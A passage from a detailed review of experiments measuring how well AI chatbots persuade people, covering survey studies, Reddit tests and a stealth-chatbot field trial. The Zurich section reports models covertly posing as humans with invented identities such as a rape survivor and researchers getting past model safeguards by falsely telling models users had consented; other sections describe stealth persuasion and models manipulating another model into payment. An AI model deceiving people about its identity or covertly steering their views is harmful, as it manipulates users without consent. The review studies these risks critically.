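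The team also estimated what a propagandist could achieve by combining the best model, instructions and training. They used a statistical model to predict which 500 conversations would be most persuasive, then measured how far those participants had moved. The effect was 15.9 points overall and 26.1 among people who initially disagreed, though the second estimate is rough because only some of the 500 were in that group. It is still almost three times the headline average, and safety evaluations are supposed to identify this sort of worst case.

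The content of the models' messages mattered more than personalisation. Instructing models to supply facts and evidence produced an effect of 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for instructing them simply to be as persuasive as possible. Personalisation added only about 0.4 points. In the first experiment, it meant giving the model the participant's rating and written reasons for it, so telling the model that someone disagreed, and why, made little difference on average.

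The researchers also had some participants read a 200-word message by GPT-4o instead of talking to it. The message moved them by 6.1 points, about two-thirds as much as a conversation did. This gives some idea of how much persuasion goes uncounted when a control group reads one-sided text, as it did in Google DeepMind's evaluation.

For personalisation, Hackenburg and colleagues recorded two measures of strength of view in a very large sample: how confident participants were in their view and how important the issue was to them. They didn't report whether confident or committed opponents moved less than the rest, but they could check this without recruiting anyone else.

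The UK AI Security Institute team describes its participants as a convenience sample. Weighting the results to match the British population on age, sex and education hardly changed them, but weighting can't correct for participants who may be unusually willing to discuss politics with a chatbot. The team reasonably argues that comparisons between models or instructions should carry over to other samples better than the absolute effects do. However, a safety threshold depends on the absolute effects.

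### Models against laypeople, canvassers and debaters

An effect of 9 or 15 points is hard to judge without knowing what a skilled person could do. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI models with human persuaders in four experiments between October 2025 and May 2026. In all, 6,923 people from Prolific had 18,978 text conversations. In the first three experiments, each conversation was about one of ten British policy stances. Participants rated the stance, and a computer then matched them with a model, a human persuader or, in the control group, a chatbot that discussed a non-political topic. They didn't know whether their partner was human.

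The experiments compared the AI with skilled human persuaders. The selected laypeople were roughly the top tenth of 1,154 people in a persuasion tournament. The debaters had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They researched the issues in advance and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The canvassers came from a fundraising firm and had typically held about 10,000 conversations in their careers. Of the debaters, 43 returned after spending eight hours with a coaching tool that let them practise against the AI and see what it would have written in their place.

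The table gives each group's effect against the control group and the models' lead over it, in percentage points.

| Persuaders | Number | Effect | Models' lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary laypeople | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Selected laypeople | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Coached elite debaters | 43 | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The models' effect was about 13 or 14 points, depending on which experiments the team pooled. Their leads also vary with the pooling, and their lead over uncoached debaters was 6.0 points in another analysis.

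These effects aren't directly comparable with the 9.4 points in the earlier study. The models were mostly newer, and all were instructed to supply information, the approach that had worked best before. The debaters also voted for the stances they expected to argue most persuasively, and all the other persuaders, including the models, argued for those stances. This was fair to the humans, but it probably made all the effects larger than they would have been on ten stances chosen at random.

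The models seem to have been more persuasive largely because they wrote more. They wrote 294 words per message almost instantly, while debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When the team limited the models to human message length and speed, their lead over the coached debaters disappeared. The number of checkable claims in a conversation predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate ones.

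### Why the lead shrinks among people who agree

The models' lead over humans depended on participants' prior views. It was 8.7 points at the 25th percentile of initial agreement and 3.7 points at the 75th. It's tempting to read this as the model moving sceptical people by 8.7 points and sympathetic people by 3.7, but each number is a gap between two persuaders:

lead = model's effect − human persuaders' effect

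Very different pairs of effects can produce the same lead. The effects in this table are invented, but the leads are the real ones.

| Possibility | Initial agreement | Model's effect | Humans' effect | Lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptics are easier to move | 25th percentile | 18.0 | 9.3 | 8.7 |
| | 75th percentile | 8.0 | 4.3 | 3.7 |
| Sceptics are harder to move | 25th percentile | 11.0 | 2.3 | 8.7 |
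| | 75th percentile | 15.0 | 11.3 | 3.7 |

If sceptics are harder to move, the model persuades them less than it persuades sympathetic people, but its lead over the humans is still larger with sceptics because the humans hardly persuade them at all. The leads alone don't show which possibility is right, but the earlier study makes the first more likely, since models there had a larger effect on people who disagreed.

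A ceiling effect can also shrink the lead without a change in the quality of the arguments. If a debater completely convinces a participant who starts at 90, she rises by 10 points. A model with far better arguments can't raise her any further, so its lead is zero. If she starts at 30, the same model could raise her by more than the debater does. Hackenburg and colleagues acknowledge that part of the difference may arise because people who already agreed had limited room to move.

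Another complication is that percentiles rank participants against each other. Someone at the 25th percentile agrees less than three-quarters of the sample do, but might still score above 50 on a popular stance. The 8.7-point lead is therefore not an estimate for people who opposed the stance.

Of the 14 participant characteristics the team tested, only one other, knowledge of the issue, significantly changed the lead. The lead was 7.0 points among people who knew less and 5.4 among those who knew more. This fits the suggestion from the election experiments that arguments are less persuasive to people who have heard them before, though here too the figures compare persuaders and don't measure the model's own effect.

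### How many opponents changed sides

In the same study, 48 per cent of participants who initially opposed their assigned stance supported it after talking to a model, compared with 24 to 34 per cent after talking to a human, depending on the type of persuader. Overall, models converted 16.5 percentage points more opponents than humans did, with a margin of error from 12.9 to 20.1. This difference is more informative than the 48 per cent, because regression to the mean should produce about as many conversions with human persuaders as with models.

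Google DeepMind's evaluation produced a similar rate on policy questions, though the match may be partly luck because the countries, questions and scoring rules differed. In both evaluations, nearly half of the paid panel members who disagreed with a model about policy agreed with it a few minutes later.

The conversion rate here also depends on how many opponents started near the midpoint. The debaters had a reason to choose stances with many lukewarm opponents, who are the easiest to persuade, so the rate among people with firm views could be much lower. Conversions also might not last, since most of the models' effect had faded when the team surveyed participants again 5 to 10 months later.

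### From opinions to petitions and donations

Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, ran two experiments with 14,779 British adults to test whether models could get people to act. A computer assigned each participant one of eight real petitions, on subjects such as voting reform, facial recognition and the treatment of pigs. Participants could sign the petition after talking to a model or, in the control group, chatting about an unrelated topic. A signature counted only if they entered their name and email address, agreed to receive updates and submitted the form.

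Talking to a persuasive model raised the share of participants who signed a petition by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second. In the first, participants also gave an extra 4.9 per cent of their bonus, or about 8 pence, to the organisation behind the petition.

The team then checked whether the conditions that changed opinions most also produced the most signatures. The correlation between the two effects was 0.05 across 15 combinations of models and instructions in the first experiment, and 0.18 across eight persuasion strategies in the second. A correlation of 0 means no linear relationship, and 1 means a perfect positive one.

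These correlations are based on only eight strategies, so the result is compatible with a true correlation anywhere from about −0.6 to 0.8. They also compare strategies rather than individual participants, so the participants who changed their minds may still have been more likely to sign.

The results for particular strategies are more convincing. Presenting facts about the issue was among the most effective ways to change opinions in the second experiment, but it produced the smallest increase in signatures, at 16.2 points. A strategy that let the model combine several techniques, such as emotional appeals and asking people to plan when and how they would act, increased signatures by 23.7 points. An evaluator who measured only opinions might therefore pick the wrong strategy as the most dangerous.

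Participants' prior views may help explain this. In an exploratory analysis, Hackenburg and colleagues found that opinions changed mainly among people who had not already supported the petition, while the extra signatures came mainly from people who had. Their checks suggested that ceiling effects did not explain this pattern. However, the first experiment counted everyone who scored 5 or lower on a seven-point scale as a "non-supporter", so the group included people who were neutral or mildly agreed.

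If this pattern holds, the best sample depends on what the evaluator wants to measure. A model will look weak at changing opinions if the panel is full of supporters, but it could look weak at getting people to act if the panel is made up of opponents. The pattern also suggests that many of the extra petition signatures in Google DeepMind's experiments came from people who already agreed with Gemini.

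Models also raised more money than professionals. In the fourth experiment of the study with human persuaders, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. On average, they gave 21 pence more than the control group after talking to Claude Opus 4.6, and 7 pence more after talking to a canvasser from a firm that had raised money for the charity for seven years.

But few people object to Save the Children, and many of the petitions were also for uncontroversial causes, such as protecting trees or continuing care for disabled children. The experiments show that a model can get sympathetic people to do something small that they might not otherwise have done. A harder test would be whether it could persuade people who oppose a cause, for example by getting the delivery driver to sign a petition for the car-free centre she has been campaigning against.

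## Reddit's r/changemyview: people who invite counterarguments

Survey researchers have to search for people who disagree with a model, or assign claims at random and rely on enough participants disagreeing. On r/changemyview, a Reddit forum with almost 4 million users, people post a view they hold, give their reasons, and ask strangers to argue against it. The rules require every direct reply to challenge at least part of the view. A poster who changes her mind answers the successful reply with a *delta* (Δ) and explains what changed. A program called DeltaBot confirms the award and keeps a leaderboard of deltas.

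### What a delta records

Researchers still use an archive of the forum's early discussions that Tan, Niculae and colleagues introduced in *Winning Arguments* (2016). *I understand your perspective* (2026) draws on the archive's 20,626 posts and roughly 1.26 million comments, all from before 2016, so no language model can have written any of them. *ARGUS* (2026), a study of storytelling in arguments, chose the forum because its discussions resemble everyday arguments on social media and its users mark the replies that persuaded them. The forum gives evaluators people's views in their own words, real disagreement and a record of which replies changed people's minds, without their having to pay a panel.

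But the people who post there are unusual opponents. The forum describes them as people who "accept that they may be wrong or want help changing their view". The delivery driver who campaigns against the car-free centre wants to win the argument, so she has little reason to post. A model that does well on the forum may do much worse with her. Some posters also have little at stake, since the subjects include whether guests should take their shoes off.

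A delta is a rough measure of persuasion. *Change My View?* (2026) points out that posters can only give one or withhold it, which almost certainly hides smaller changes of mind. Posters can also give a delta without abandoning their original view. In one discussion, a poster argued that teachers of hard-to-staff subjects should earn more than other teachers. He gave a delta to a reply that raised factors he had ignored, and another to the suggestion that all teachers should earn more. He could have accepted both points and still wanted a bonus for physics teachers. Some posters may also give deltas out of politeness, because the forum exists to celebrate changed minds.

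### OpenAI's test with archived posts

OpenAI (2025) described a test based on the forum in its safety report for o3-mini, a model it released that January. It collected existing posts, along with human replies that it called persuasive, and had its models write replies to the same posts. It then showed human evaluators each post with either a human reply or a model's reply, and asked them to grade the reply's persuasiveness from 1 to 5. OpenAI collected 3,000 of these grades and calculated a percentile:

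model's percentile = probability that a random model reply gets a higher grade than a random human reply

GPT-4o, o1 and o3-mini all scored between the 80th and 90th percentiles. OpenAI would have considered a score well above the 95th percentile clearly superhuman. It rated o3-mini's persuasion risk as medium based on this result and three other tests. Medium was the highest level at which its rules then allowed a release.

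The percentile depends on the human replies as much as on the model. If every human reply gets a 2 and every model reply gets a 3, the model reaches the 100th percentile with mediocre arguments. If the human grades are instead spread evenly from 1 to 5, a model that always gets a 4 makes better arguments but beats only 60 per cent of the human replies. OpenAI did not explain whether "persuasive" human replies meant replies that had won deltas. Beating 80 to 90 per cent of delta winners would be far more impressive than beating that share of ordinary comments.

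The original posters disagreed with the models but never saw their replies, so the test did not measure whether the replies would change the posters' minds. Evaluators rated arguments meant for someone else, and OpenAI did not report the evaluators' own views on the subject. An evaluator who likes to keep her shoes on may rate an argument for shoes indoors highly, even if it would not persuade a poster who worries about dirt.

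Ratings like these can still show whether one model writes more convincing-looking arguments than another, and a company can repeat the test for every new model without deceiving anyone. To find out whether the ratings also predict persuasion, OpenAI could have mixed in old replies, some that had won deltas and some that hadn't, and checked whether evaluators gave the winners higher grades. A language model used as the judge would need the same check. *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?* (2026) compared models' judgements with the forum's records of how people had changed their views and found systematic differences.

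OpenAI rated o3-mini's persuasion risk without measuring anyone's beliefs before and after an argument. Besides the forum test, it ran three persuasion tests. In one, people chose the more persuasive of two political messages. In the other two, a model tried to manipulate GPT-4o into making a payment or saying a codeword. OpenAI stopped using the forum test in release decisions a few months later, when it stopped tracking persuasion as a risk category.

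### The Zurich experiment

Between November 2024 and March 2025, researchers from the University of Zurich did put models' arguments in front of real posters, without telling them. The team, which has stayed anonymous, summarised the results in a short draft, *Can AI Change Your View?* (2025). It randomly assigned each new post to one of three kinds of reply:

- *Generic* replies came from models that saw only the post.
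- *Personalised* replies came from models that also received the poster's likely gender, age, ethnicity, location and politics. Another model had guessed these from the poster's last 100 posts and comments.
- *Community-aligned* replies came from a version of GPT-4o that the team had trained on comments that had won deltas.

For each post, the software wrote 16 candidate replies and a language model picked the winner in a knockout tournament. A researcher reviewed the comments for harmful content. The software posted each reply after a random delay, typically about 15 minutes, to make it look as though a person had written it.

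The table shows how often the replies won a delta.

| Source of reply | Share winning a delta | Margin of error |
|---|---|---|
| Personalised AI | 18.0% | 13–25% |
| Generic AI | 16.8% | 12–23% |
| Community-aligned AI | 9.0% | 5–14% |
| Human users | 2.7% | 2–3% |

The small gap between personalised and generic replies could easily be due to chance, which fits the UK AI Security Institute's finding that personalisation adds very little. The community-aligned model won about half as many deltas as the others, even though the team had trained it on successful comments.

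The researchers also compared their replies with the records of individual users who had posted at least 30 comments in the previous year. The personalised replies did better than 99 per cent of these users, and better than 98 per cent of the "experts" among them, who had earned at least 30 deltas.

### Why the human comparison is weak

The team randomly assigned posts to one of three kinds of AI reply, but not to AI or human replies, so only the comparison among those three is a proper experiment. The human figure covers every direct reply that users chose to write, including hasty ones, whereas each AI reply was selected as the best of 16. Comparing the AI with experienced users only partly corrects for this, because they don't usually write 16 drafts.

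The human success rate also depends on how many people reply. If 20 users answer a post and the poster gives one delta, the human rate is 5 per cent, even though a human changed the poster's mind. An early AI reply may also get a delta for a point that many other users would have made later. The researchers say their results held up when they accounted for how quickly each comment appeared, but the number of competing replies could still matter.

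Missing posts are a bigger problem. The models commented on 1,061 posts, but the team dropped every post that later disappeared, leaving 478. If posters who disliked the replies were more likely to delete their posts, or if moderators removed posts when the posters wouldn't engage, the remaining posters would be unusually easy to persuade. The draft doesn't state whether the human figure also excludes deleted posts.

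Another count gives an idea of how much this might matter. The AI accounts received 137 deltas altogether, according to The Decoder's *Researchers used AI to manipulate Reddit users, scrapped study after backlash*. The archive that moderators later released contains 1,532 comments from those accounts, so about 9 per cent won a delta, compared with an average of roughly 15 per cent across the three conditions in the draft. The two figures don't cover exactly the same comments, and some deltas may have come from users other than the original poster. Still, 9 per cent is about three times the human rate, so the AI's advantage may be real but smaller than the draft suggests.

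In *We can't tell if we're being persuaded by a person*, Alpert and Adams (2025) object that the team did not control for bots, trolls or the way the forum rewards deltas. They suggest that some of the models may have been persuading other models. Reddit has bots, but nobody has shown that they wrote enough of these posts to explain the result.

### Invented lives

The models also adopted whatever identity suited the argument, which most human debaters can't do honestly. 404 Media's *Researchers Secretly Ran a Massive, Unauthorized AI Persuasion Experiment on Reddit Users* quotes one account that posed as a man who had survived statutory rape at 15, and another that criticised the Black Lives Matter movement "as a Black man". A third claimed to work at a domestic violence shelter.

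*How Far Did They Go?* (Jaidka and Ahmed, 2026) used a language model to classify the released comments and found that 43 per cent claimed a personal or professional identity. Sixty-five per cent appealed to first-hand experience, which a language model doesn't have. Earlier studies found that most human counterarguments on the forum made no claim to authority of any kind, but Jaidka and Ahmed did not compare human and AI replies within the same discussions.

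The invented identities make the delta rates harder to interpret. Someone who changes her mind about domestic violence after reading a comment from a model posing as a shelter worker is responding partly to made-up evidence. Jaidka and Ahmed did not test whether comments with invented identities won more deltas, and the archive doesn't show which condition each comment came from. The experiment measured how persuasive models can be when they can lie about who they are. Its results are relevant to covert propaganda, but they can't be compared directly with those of the survey experiments in which participants knew they were talking to an AI.

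### The dispute over consent

The researchers wanted to avoid a weakness of survey experiments, whose participants are paid and know they are being watched. They argued that telling users about the AI would have made the study unfeasible. Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025) reproduces a note in which they apologised for breaking the forum's rule against AI-generated comments, but said the subject was important enough to justify it. They also pointed out that people come to the forum asking for arguments against their views.

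The posters had asked for arguments from people, though, and had not agreed to take part in research or to have a model guess their ethnicity and politics. The moderators learned of the experiment from the researchers in March 2025, after it had ended, and told the forum's users on 26 April. They complained to the university and asked it to block publication. One moderator told Retraction Watch that the moderators were happy to help researchers who asked first, but could not accept anyone "actively manipulating members". The moderators contrasted the experiment with OpenAI's test, which used a downloaded copy of the forum and did not experiment on its users.

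The models' built-in safeguards might have interfered with the study. According to Alpert and Adams, the researchers dealt with this by telling the models that the users had given informed consent.

The university's ethics committee had seen the plan a year earlier. According to Swissinfo, it called the study "exceptionally challenging" and recommended that the researchers inform participants as much as possible and follow the platform's rules. After the moderators complained, the university gave the lead researcher a formal warning. But it also told the moderators that the project had produced important insights, that the risks were minimal and that suppressing the results would be disproportionate. The university told Research Live that the researchers had then decided not to publish (*Researchers used Reddit to conduct undisclosed AI-based study*). The committee planned stricter reviews.

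Reddit responded more severely and banned the accounts. Its chief legal officer, Ben Lee, called the experiment "deeply wrong on both a moral and legal level" and announced formal legal demands, as reported in 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment*. The researchers had written that no user ever raised a concern that AI might be behind the comments, but Reddit did detect many of the accounts. Alpert and Adams say it removed 21 of 34, though it is unclear when.

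In Horizons' *The Reddit moderators rightfully think of themselves as protectors* (2025), the bioethicist Samia Hurst explains that a committee may allow research without consent if the risk is no greater than in daily life, no other method can answer the question, and the knowledge is valuable enough to justify it. Researchers must then tell participants as soon as possible and let them withdraw their data. Hurst would also have required the moderators' permission, and thinks that posing as a trauma therapist probably meant the study was no longer low-risk.

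By that standard, the Zurich team's need for surprise was a reason not to label each comment as AI-written, but it didn't justify bypassing the moderators or having an AI pose as a rape survivor. With the moderators' agreement, researchers could ask users to consent in advance to a study in which some replies over the next six months might come from an AI, without revealing which ones. They could also forbid the models to claim a human identity. People who signed up might be more suspicious than ordinary posters, or more open to persuasion, so the results would be somewhat less realistic. But researchers could randomly assign their posts to get an AI reply or none, then ask every poster to rate the original view again. That would measure how much the AI changed people's minds, which the Zurich experiment could not do.

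## An eight-week field experiment: chatbot users who did not ask for an argument

Unlike people who post on r/changemyview, most people who open a chatbot don't want someone to argue with them. *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) cites an analysis of more than 1.1 million ChatGPT conversations in which practical guidance, information seeking and writing together made up about 77 per cent of use. Anyone who wanted to change people's political views through an ordinary chatbot would have to wait for politics to come up, or steer the conversation towards it.

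Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested what happens when the chatbot waits. He randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups:

- The *stealth* group used a custom-built chatbot for eight weeks. Whenever a particular economic policy came up naturally, it quietly argued against the participant's prior view.
- The control group used an unmodified chatbot.
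- The *open* group used an unmodified chatbot and then had one openly persuasive conversation.

Eight weeks of stealth persuasion moved attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, while the single open conversation moved them by 0.36. A standard deviation measures how widely people's answers vary. If it were 30 points on a scale from 0 to 100, the two effects would be about 1 and 11 points. Kalla also expresses the two effects as changes of 1 and 21 percentage points on a policy question with two possible answers. The 21 points are a change in the share of people on each side, so they aren't comparable with the average shifts of 9 or 15 points in the UK AI Security Institute's experiments.

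The stealth effect is probably too small for an experiment of this size to measure well. If the three groups were equal, with about 1,050 people in each, the margin of error on a difference between two of them would be roughly 0.09 standard deviations, or less if the analysis adjusted for people's earlier answers. Stealth persuasion may have had no effect, or an effect of 0.12, three times the estimate. Even that would be only a third of the effect of one open conversation.

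### Why one conversation beat eight weeks

Random assignment should have given the groups the same mix of prior views, held equally strongly. If the chatbot in the open conversation also argued against each participant's prior view, disagreement can't explain the gap, because both groups encountered it. The remaining possible explanations would be how often participants heard an argument, how openly the chatbot argued, and when it did so.

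Everyone in the open group was supposed to have the persuasive conversation, but people in the stealth group heard an argument only if the policy came up. Suppose a stealthy argument was exactly as persuasive as an open one to those who heard it. Then:

average effect = share of participants who discussed the policy × effect on those who did

An effect of 0.36 would average out to 0.034 if about 9 per cent of participants discussed the policy. On the two-answer question, the same calculation (1 ÷ 21) gives about 5 per cent. It's easy to believe that only one user in ten or twenty discussed a given economic policy during eight weeks of asking about recipes, emails and homework. So the result is consistent with either weak arguments that many people heard or strong arguments that very few heard.

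Chat logs could separate these possibilities. The two chatbots should behave alike until a user first mentions the policy, so the people who mention it should be similar in both groups. Comparing their final attitudes between the groups would show how much stealthy arguments changed the minds of people who received them. Comparing users who raised the policy with users in the same group who didn't would be misleading, because someone who asks a chatbot about economic policy probably differs from someone who only asks about recipes.

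Openness may matter because an open persuader can press its case for several rounds, while a stealthy one has to fit its argument into help with something else and may reveal its aim if it pushes too hard. But knowing that a chatbot is trying to persuade you doesn't seem to make it more persuasive. In *Just the facts*, telling conspiracy believers about the AI's aim made no detectable difference. In *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (DiGiuseppe and Robison, 2026), 2,144 Americans talked with ChatGPT about an economic misconception they held. A warning that the model was biased reduced persuasion by 28 per cent.

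The open conversation also came after the eight weeks of ordinary use, so its effect probably had less time to fade than the effect of a stealthy argument in the second week. Fading alone is unlikely to explain a tenfold gap. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025) found that about 40 to 60 per cent of a chatbot's effect remained after five weeks, depending on the measure. Low exposure seems the most likely explanation, though the overall effects can't confirm it.

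### Receiving a message and accepting it

Kalla concludes that survey experiments probably overstate the persuasive risk of AI to democracies, because a chatbot can't force its users into an openly persuasive conversation. Chen and colleagues had made a similar case the year before, using a distinction that the political scientist John Zaller drew in 1992 between receiving a message and accepting it. Spelled out, the argument goes like this:

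1. A message changes someone's mind only if she receives it and then accepts it.
2. Survey experiments pay people to receive the message, so they measure only acceptance.
3. Outside experiments, very few people would receive a long persuasive message from a chatbot.
4. Those few are not so easy to persuade that they make up for the small numbers.
5. So a survey experiment overstates how much the model would change the views of the public.

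A message has to reach people before it can persuade them, and paid surveys largely ensure that it does. There is good evidence that few people would volunteer to listen. When Chen and colleagues advertised on Meta's social networks, offering $1 for a conversation with a chatbot, 73 of the 8,253 people who saw the advertisement (less than 1 per cent) sent the chatbot at least two messages.

Campaigns have had similar trouble. *Where is all the AI persuasion?* (Tadepalli, 2026) describes a campaign in the 2026 midterm elections whose texting chatbots got a response from 1.7 per cent of the voters it targeted. Of those who responded, 10 to 20 per cent stayed engaged for an hour or more, or about two or three of every 1,000 voters targeted. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, calls persuasiveness the easy part. He thinks getting someone's attention is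 difficult, and shifting a view they already hold is harder still.

There is much less evidence for step 4. The people who agree to talk might be unusually open to persuasion, or they might be enthusiasts who already agree with the chatbot and cannot be persuaded further. The Meta recruits could have provided some evidence, but Chen and colleagues did not measure how much the conversations changed their views.

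Tadepalli tries to check the conclusion against election results. Campaigns spent at least $187 million on AI-generated advertisements in the 2026 midterms, and Republicans accounted for about 90 per cent of that. Polls in key races underestimated the Democrats by about four points, whereas effective AI persuasion might have produced a late swing to the Republicans. This doesn't tell us much about chatbots, because the money went on advertisements rather than conversations, and many other things could have moved voters or skewed the polls. Republicans might also have done worse without the advertisements.

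### What it costs to persuade a voter

Chen and colleagues combined receiving and accepting in a single estimate:

cost per persuaded voter = cost of reaching one person ÷ share of people reached who change their minds

To estimate the share, they recruited 5,198 people through Prolific. Some watched a three-minute video in which a teacher argued that undocumented immigrants should pay the lower college fees that states charge their own residents. Others chatted with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which argued for the same policy, and a control group watched an unrelated video. Both the teacher and the chatbot raised support by about 13 percentage points at first, and about 5 points of that increase remained a month later. In a second experiment, with 5,267 people and three issues, Claude 3.7 Sonnet was no more persuasive than 30- to 60-second campaign advertisements.

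The team then priced several ways of reaching people. The table shows the calculation.

| Method | Cost per person reached | Assumed lasting effect | Cost per persuaded voter |
|---|---|---|---|
| YouTube advertisement | $0.05 | 0.05 points | $100 |
| Chatbot, advertised on Meta | $3.68 | 5 points | $74 |
| Chatbot, advertised on Meta with $1 payment | $2.64 | 5 points | $53 |
| Chatbot, through Prolific | $2.39 | 5 points | $48 |

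The chatbots look cheaper largely because of the third column. Chen and colleagues asked 12 academics and campaign professionals what share of an advertisement's effect in a survey would remain on YouTube. The median answer was 14 per cent, but the team used the lowest, 1 per cent, while assuming that chatbots would keep their full effect. With the median answer, the advertisement would cost about $7 per persuaded voter, so the comparison strongly favours the chatbots. The term "persuaded voter" also overstates the result, since the experiments measured support for a policy, not votes.

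The team calculated that showing the paid Meta advertisement for the chatbot to 130 million Americans would persuade about 57,000 voters. A month of YouTube advertising to 42 million people would persuade about 21,000. That is about 0.044 per cent of the people who see the chatbot advertisement and 0.05 per cent of those who see the YouTube one. The rates are similar because a conversation with the chatbot has 100 times the assumed effect of a YouTube advertisement, but fewer than one in 100 people who see the chatbot advertisement have a conversation.

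Prolific is the cheapest source of conversations, but it has only about 110,000 active users in the United States, so persuading 5 per cent of them would change the minds of 5,500 people. Prolific users may also be atypical. When Chen and colleagues compared transcripts, Prolific participants seemed more persuadable or more willing to engage than people recruited through Meta. If so, the assumed effect of 5 points is too high for the Meta recruits, and a conversation with them would be worth less than the table suggests.

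### Newer models against campaign advertisements

Models have improved since then. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) tested seven newer models in two experiments with 19,145 people. In the first, chatbots raised support for the same immigration policy by 20.3 percentage points on average, compared with 13.5 for a campaign advertisement. On the minimum wage, they moved people by 13.6 points, compared with about 5.9 for an advertisement. That last figure came from the 2025 study, adjusted for differences between the samples, because a technical fault had replaced the new study's video with a blank page.

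In the second experiment, the models always argued against the participant's view. The question that recorded this view allowed no neutral answer, so everyone who talked to a model started out disagreeing with the position it argued for. Compared with a control group, the models increased the share of people who took the model's side by 11.8 (Grok 4) to 18.7 percentage points (Claude Sonnet 4.5).

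Kalla's open conversation had a slightly larger effect than that, at 21 points. His participants were evidently not unusually stubborn, since the same sort of people often changed sides after an open conversation. That makes the tiny stealth effect over eight weeks of ordinary use more informative.

The second experiment shows that an average can mislead even when everyone in the sample disagrees with the argument they hear. Depending on the model, people who opposed the higher minimum wage or the lower college fees moved by 17 to 26 points, while supporters who heard the case against these policies moved by 8 to 12. Participants weren't randomly assigned their politics, so the models may have argued better for liberal positions, or people who held conservative positions may have been easier to persuade. Either way, every model would have looked less persuasive if the sample had included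 more liberals.

A more persuasive model would have a larger effect on the people who talk to it, but it would not get more people to click on the unpaid Meta advertisement. If the lasting effect of a conversation rose from 5 points to 7.5, the cost per persuaded voter through that advertisement would fall from $74 to $49.

### Do volunteers hold weak views?

Tadepalli offers another reason to distrust the experiments. He argues that people willing to take part probably don't hold their beliefs very strongly, and that they give their attention to long messages from a source they trust by default. He calls this "easy-mode persuasion".

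He is right about attention, but the claim about weak beliefs is doubtful. Someone who joins a survey panel usually agrees to answer questions for money before she learns what they are about, so her joining is little evidence of how firmly she opposes immigration or a minimum wage. The conspiracy believers in *Just the facts* were also volunteers, but in one version of the experiment their belief started at 82.5 out of 100 and still fell by about 10 points.

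Other studies have found large effects on people who disagreed. *The AI's Poker Face* (2026) tested spoken conversations with a model in three conditions, and in two of them the effect was significantly stronger among participants who initially disagreed with the model. The chatbots in the 2025 experiments also still had an effect on people who had opposed the position they were arguing for. Participants who disagreed may have moved further because they had more room to move.

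Even so, the conspiracy believers who cared most about their theory changed their beliefs much less than average in the 2024 experiment. People with even more at stake may avoid such studies, and the delivery driver might close the survey as soon as a chatbot started praising car-free streets. So volunteer samples may well underrepresent the most committed opponents, even if most volunteers have real opinions.

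*AI Weakens, But Does Not Strengthen, Political Attitudes* provides a more direct test because it measured how strongly people held their views, using conversations about subjects such as housing and immigration. Models told to weaken people's stated views reduced their confidence in those views, so participants evidently had some confidence to begin with. Models told to strengthen the views did not increase confidence.

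Kalla's experiment is also evidence against weak views as the main explanation for the gap between surveys and everyday use. Both of his persuasion groups came from the same pool of volunteers, so weak views could have made both effects larger but can't explain why one was ten times the size of the other.

### Ability and reach

A model can be very persuasive and still change few minds because few people listen to it. Kalla's result mostly concerns *reach* (how many people receive an argument), while a safety evaluation usually measures *ability* (how well the model can persuade someone who is already listening). His findings therefore don't contradict the open conversation's 21 points.

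The distinction matters because reach can grow without any change in the model. Chen and colleagues warned in 2025 that the risk would probably increase as more people used chatbots. Chen, Kalla and Le raise the possibility of someone taking control of a system that people trust for political information and election advice. A user who asks such a system which candidate to vote for has already agreed to receive its answer, so nobody has to force it on her. A chatbot could also bring up the policy first, instead of waiting as Kalla's did, although more users might then notice.

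Other harms don't require persuading many people. Suppose a fraudster's chatbot messages 100,000 people, 1.7 per cent reply, and one in 100 of those hands over their savings. This would be disastrous for the 17 victims, but the average effect across everyone contacted would be only 0.017 percentage points, which no field experiment of this kind would detect. A spy who needs an employee's password may have to persuade only one person. Changing the result of an election usually takes many more, unless it is very close.

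Kalla limits his conclusion to democracies, where it is persuasive. The effect of a conversation that people were paid to have is a poor forecast of how a chatbot would change public opinion. But it would be wrong to use the same result to set a threshold for fraud, because a fraudster can ignore everyone who doesn't reply.

### Asking who would choose to listen

Ordinary survey experiments can't show whether the people who would listen are easier or harder to persuade than the rest. Researchers can find out by asking about people's choices before assigning them to a conversation. For the car-free city centre, the experiment could work like this:

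1. Participants rate the policy, then say whether they would rather chat about it or about cooking, for the same pay.
2. A computer randomly assigns them to a *free-choice* group, where they pick their conversation, or a *forced* group, where they don't.
3. Within the forced group, the computer randomly assigns people to the persuasive chatbot or the cooking chatbot, whatever they said they preferred.
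4. Everyone rates the policy again.

In the forced group, the team compares the two conversations separately among people who had wanted to discuss the policy and people who hadn't, to measure the effect on each. The free-choice group shows whether people choose what they said they would.

This can reverse a ranking of models. In the invented example below, 15 per cent of people would choose to discuss the policy. Effects are in percentage points.

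| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Effect on the 15% who would choose to listen | 14 | 6 |
| Effect on the 85% who would not | 8 | 12 |
| Average if everyone has to listen | 8.9 | 11.1 |
| Average if people choose | 2.1 | 0.9 |

Model B would seem more persuasive in an ordinary survey experiment, but if people could choose what they heard, Model A would change public opinion more than twice as much as Model B. This is because Model A's arguments work best on the people who would choose to hear them.

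The same comparison works for opponents alone if the sample is large enough. It would show whether the opponents who choose to listen are only mildly opposed, and how far the others would move if they had to listen. The delivery driver would presumably choose cooking. If she were assigned to the persuasive half of the forced group, her answers would help measure how well the model persuades people like her, even though it might never reach them in practice.

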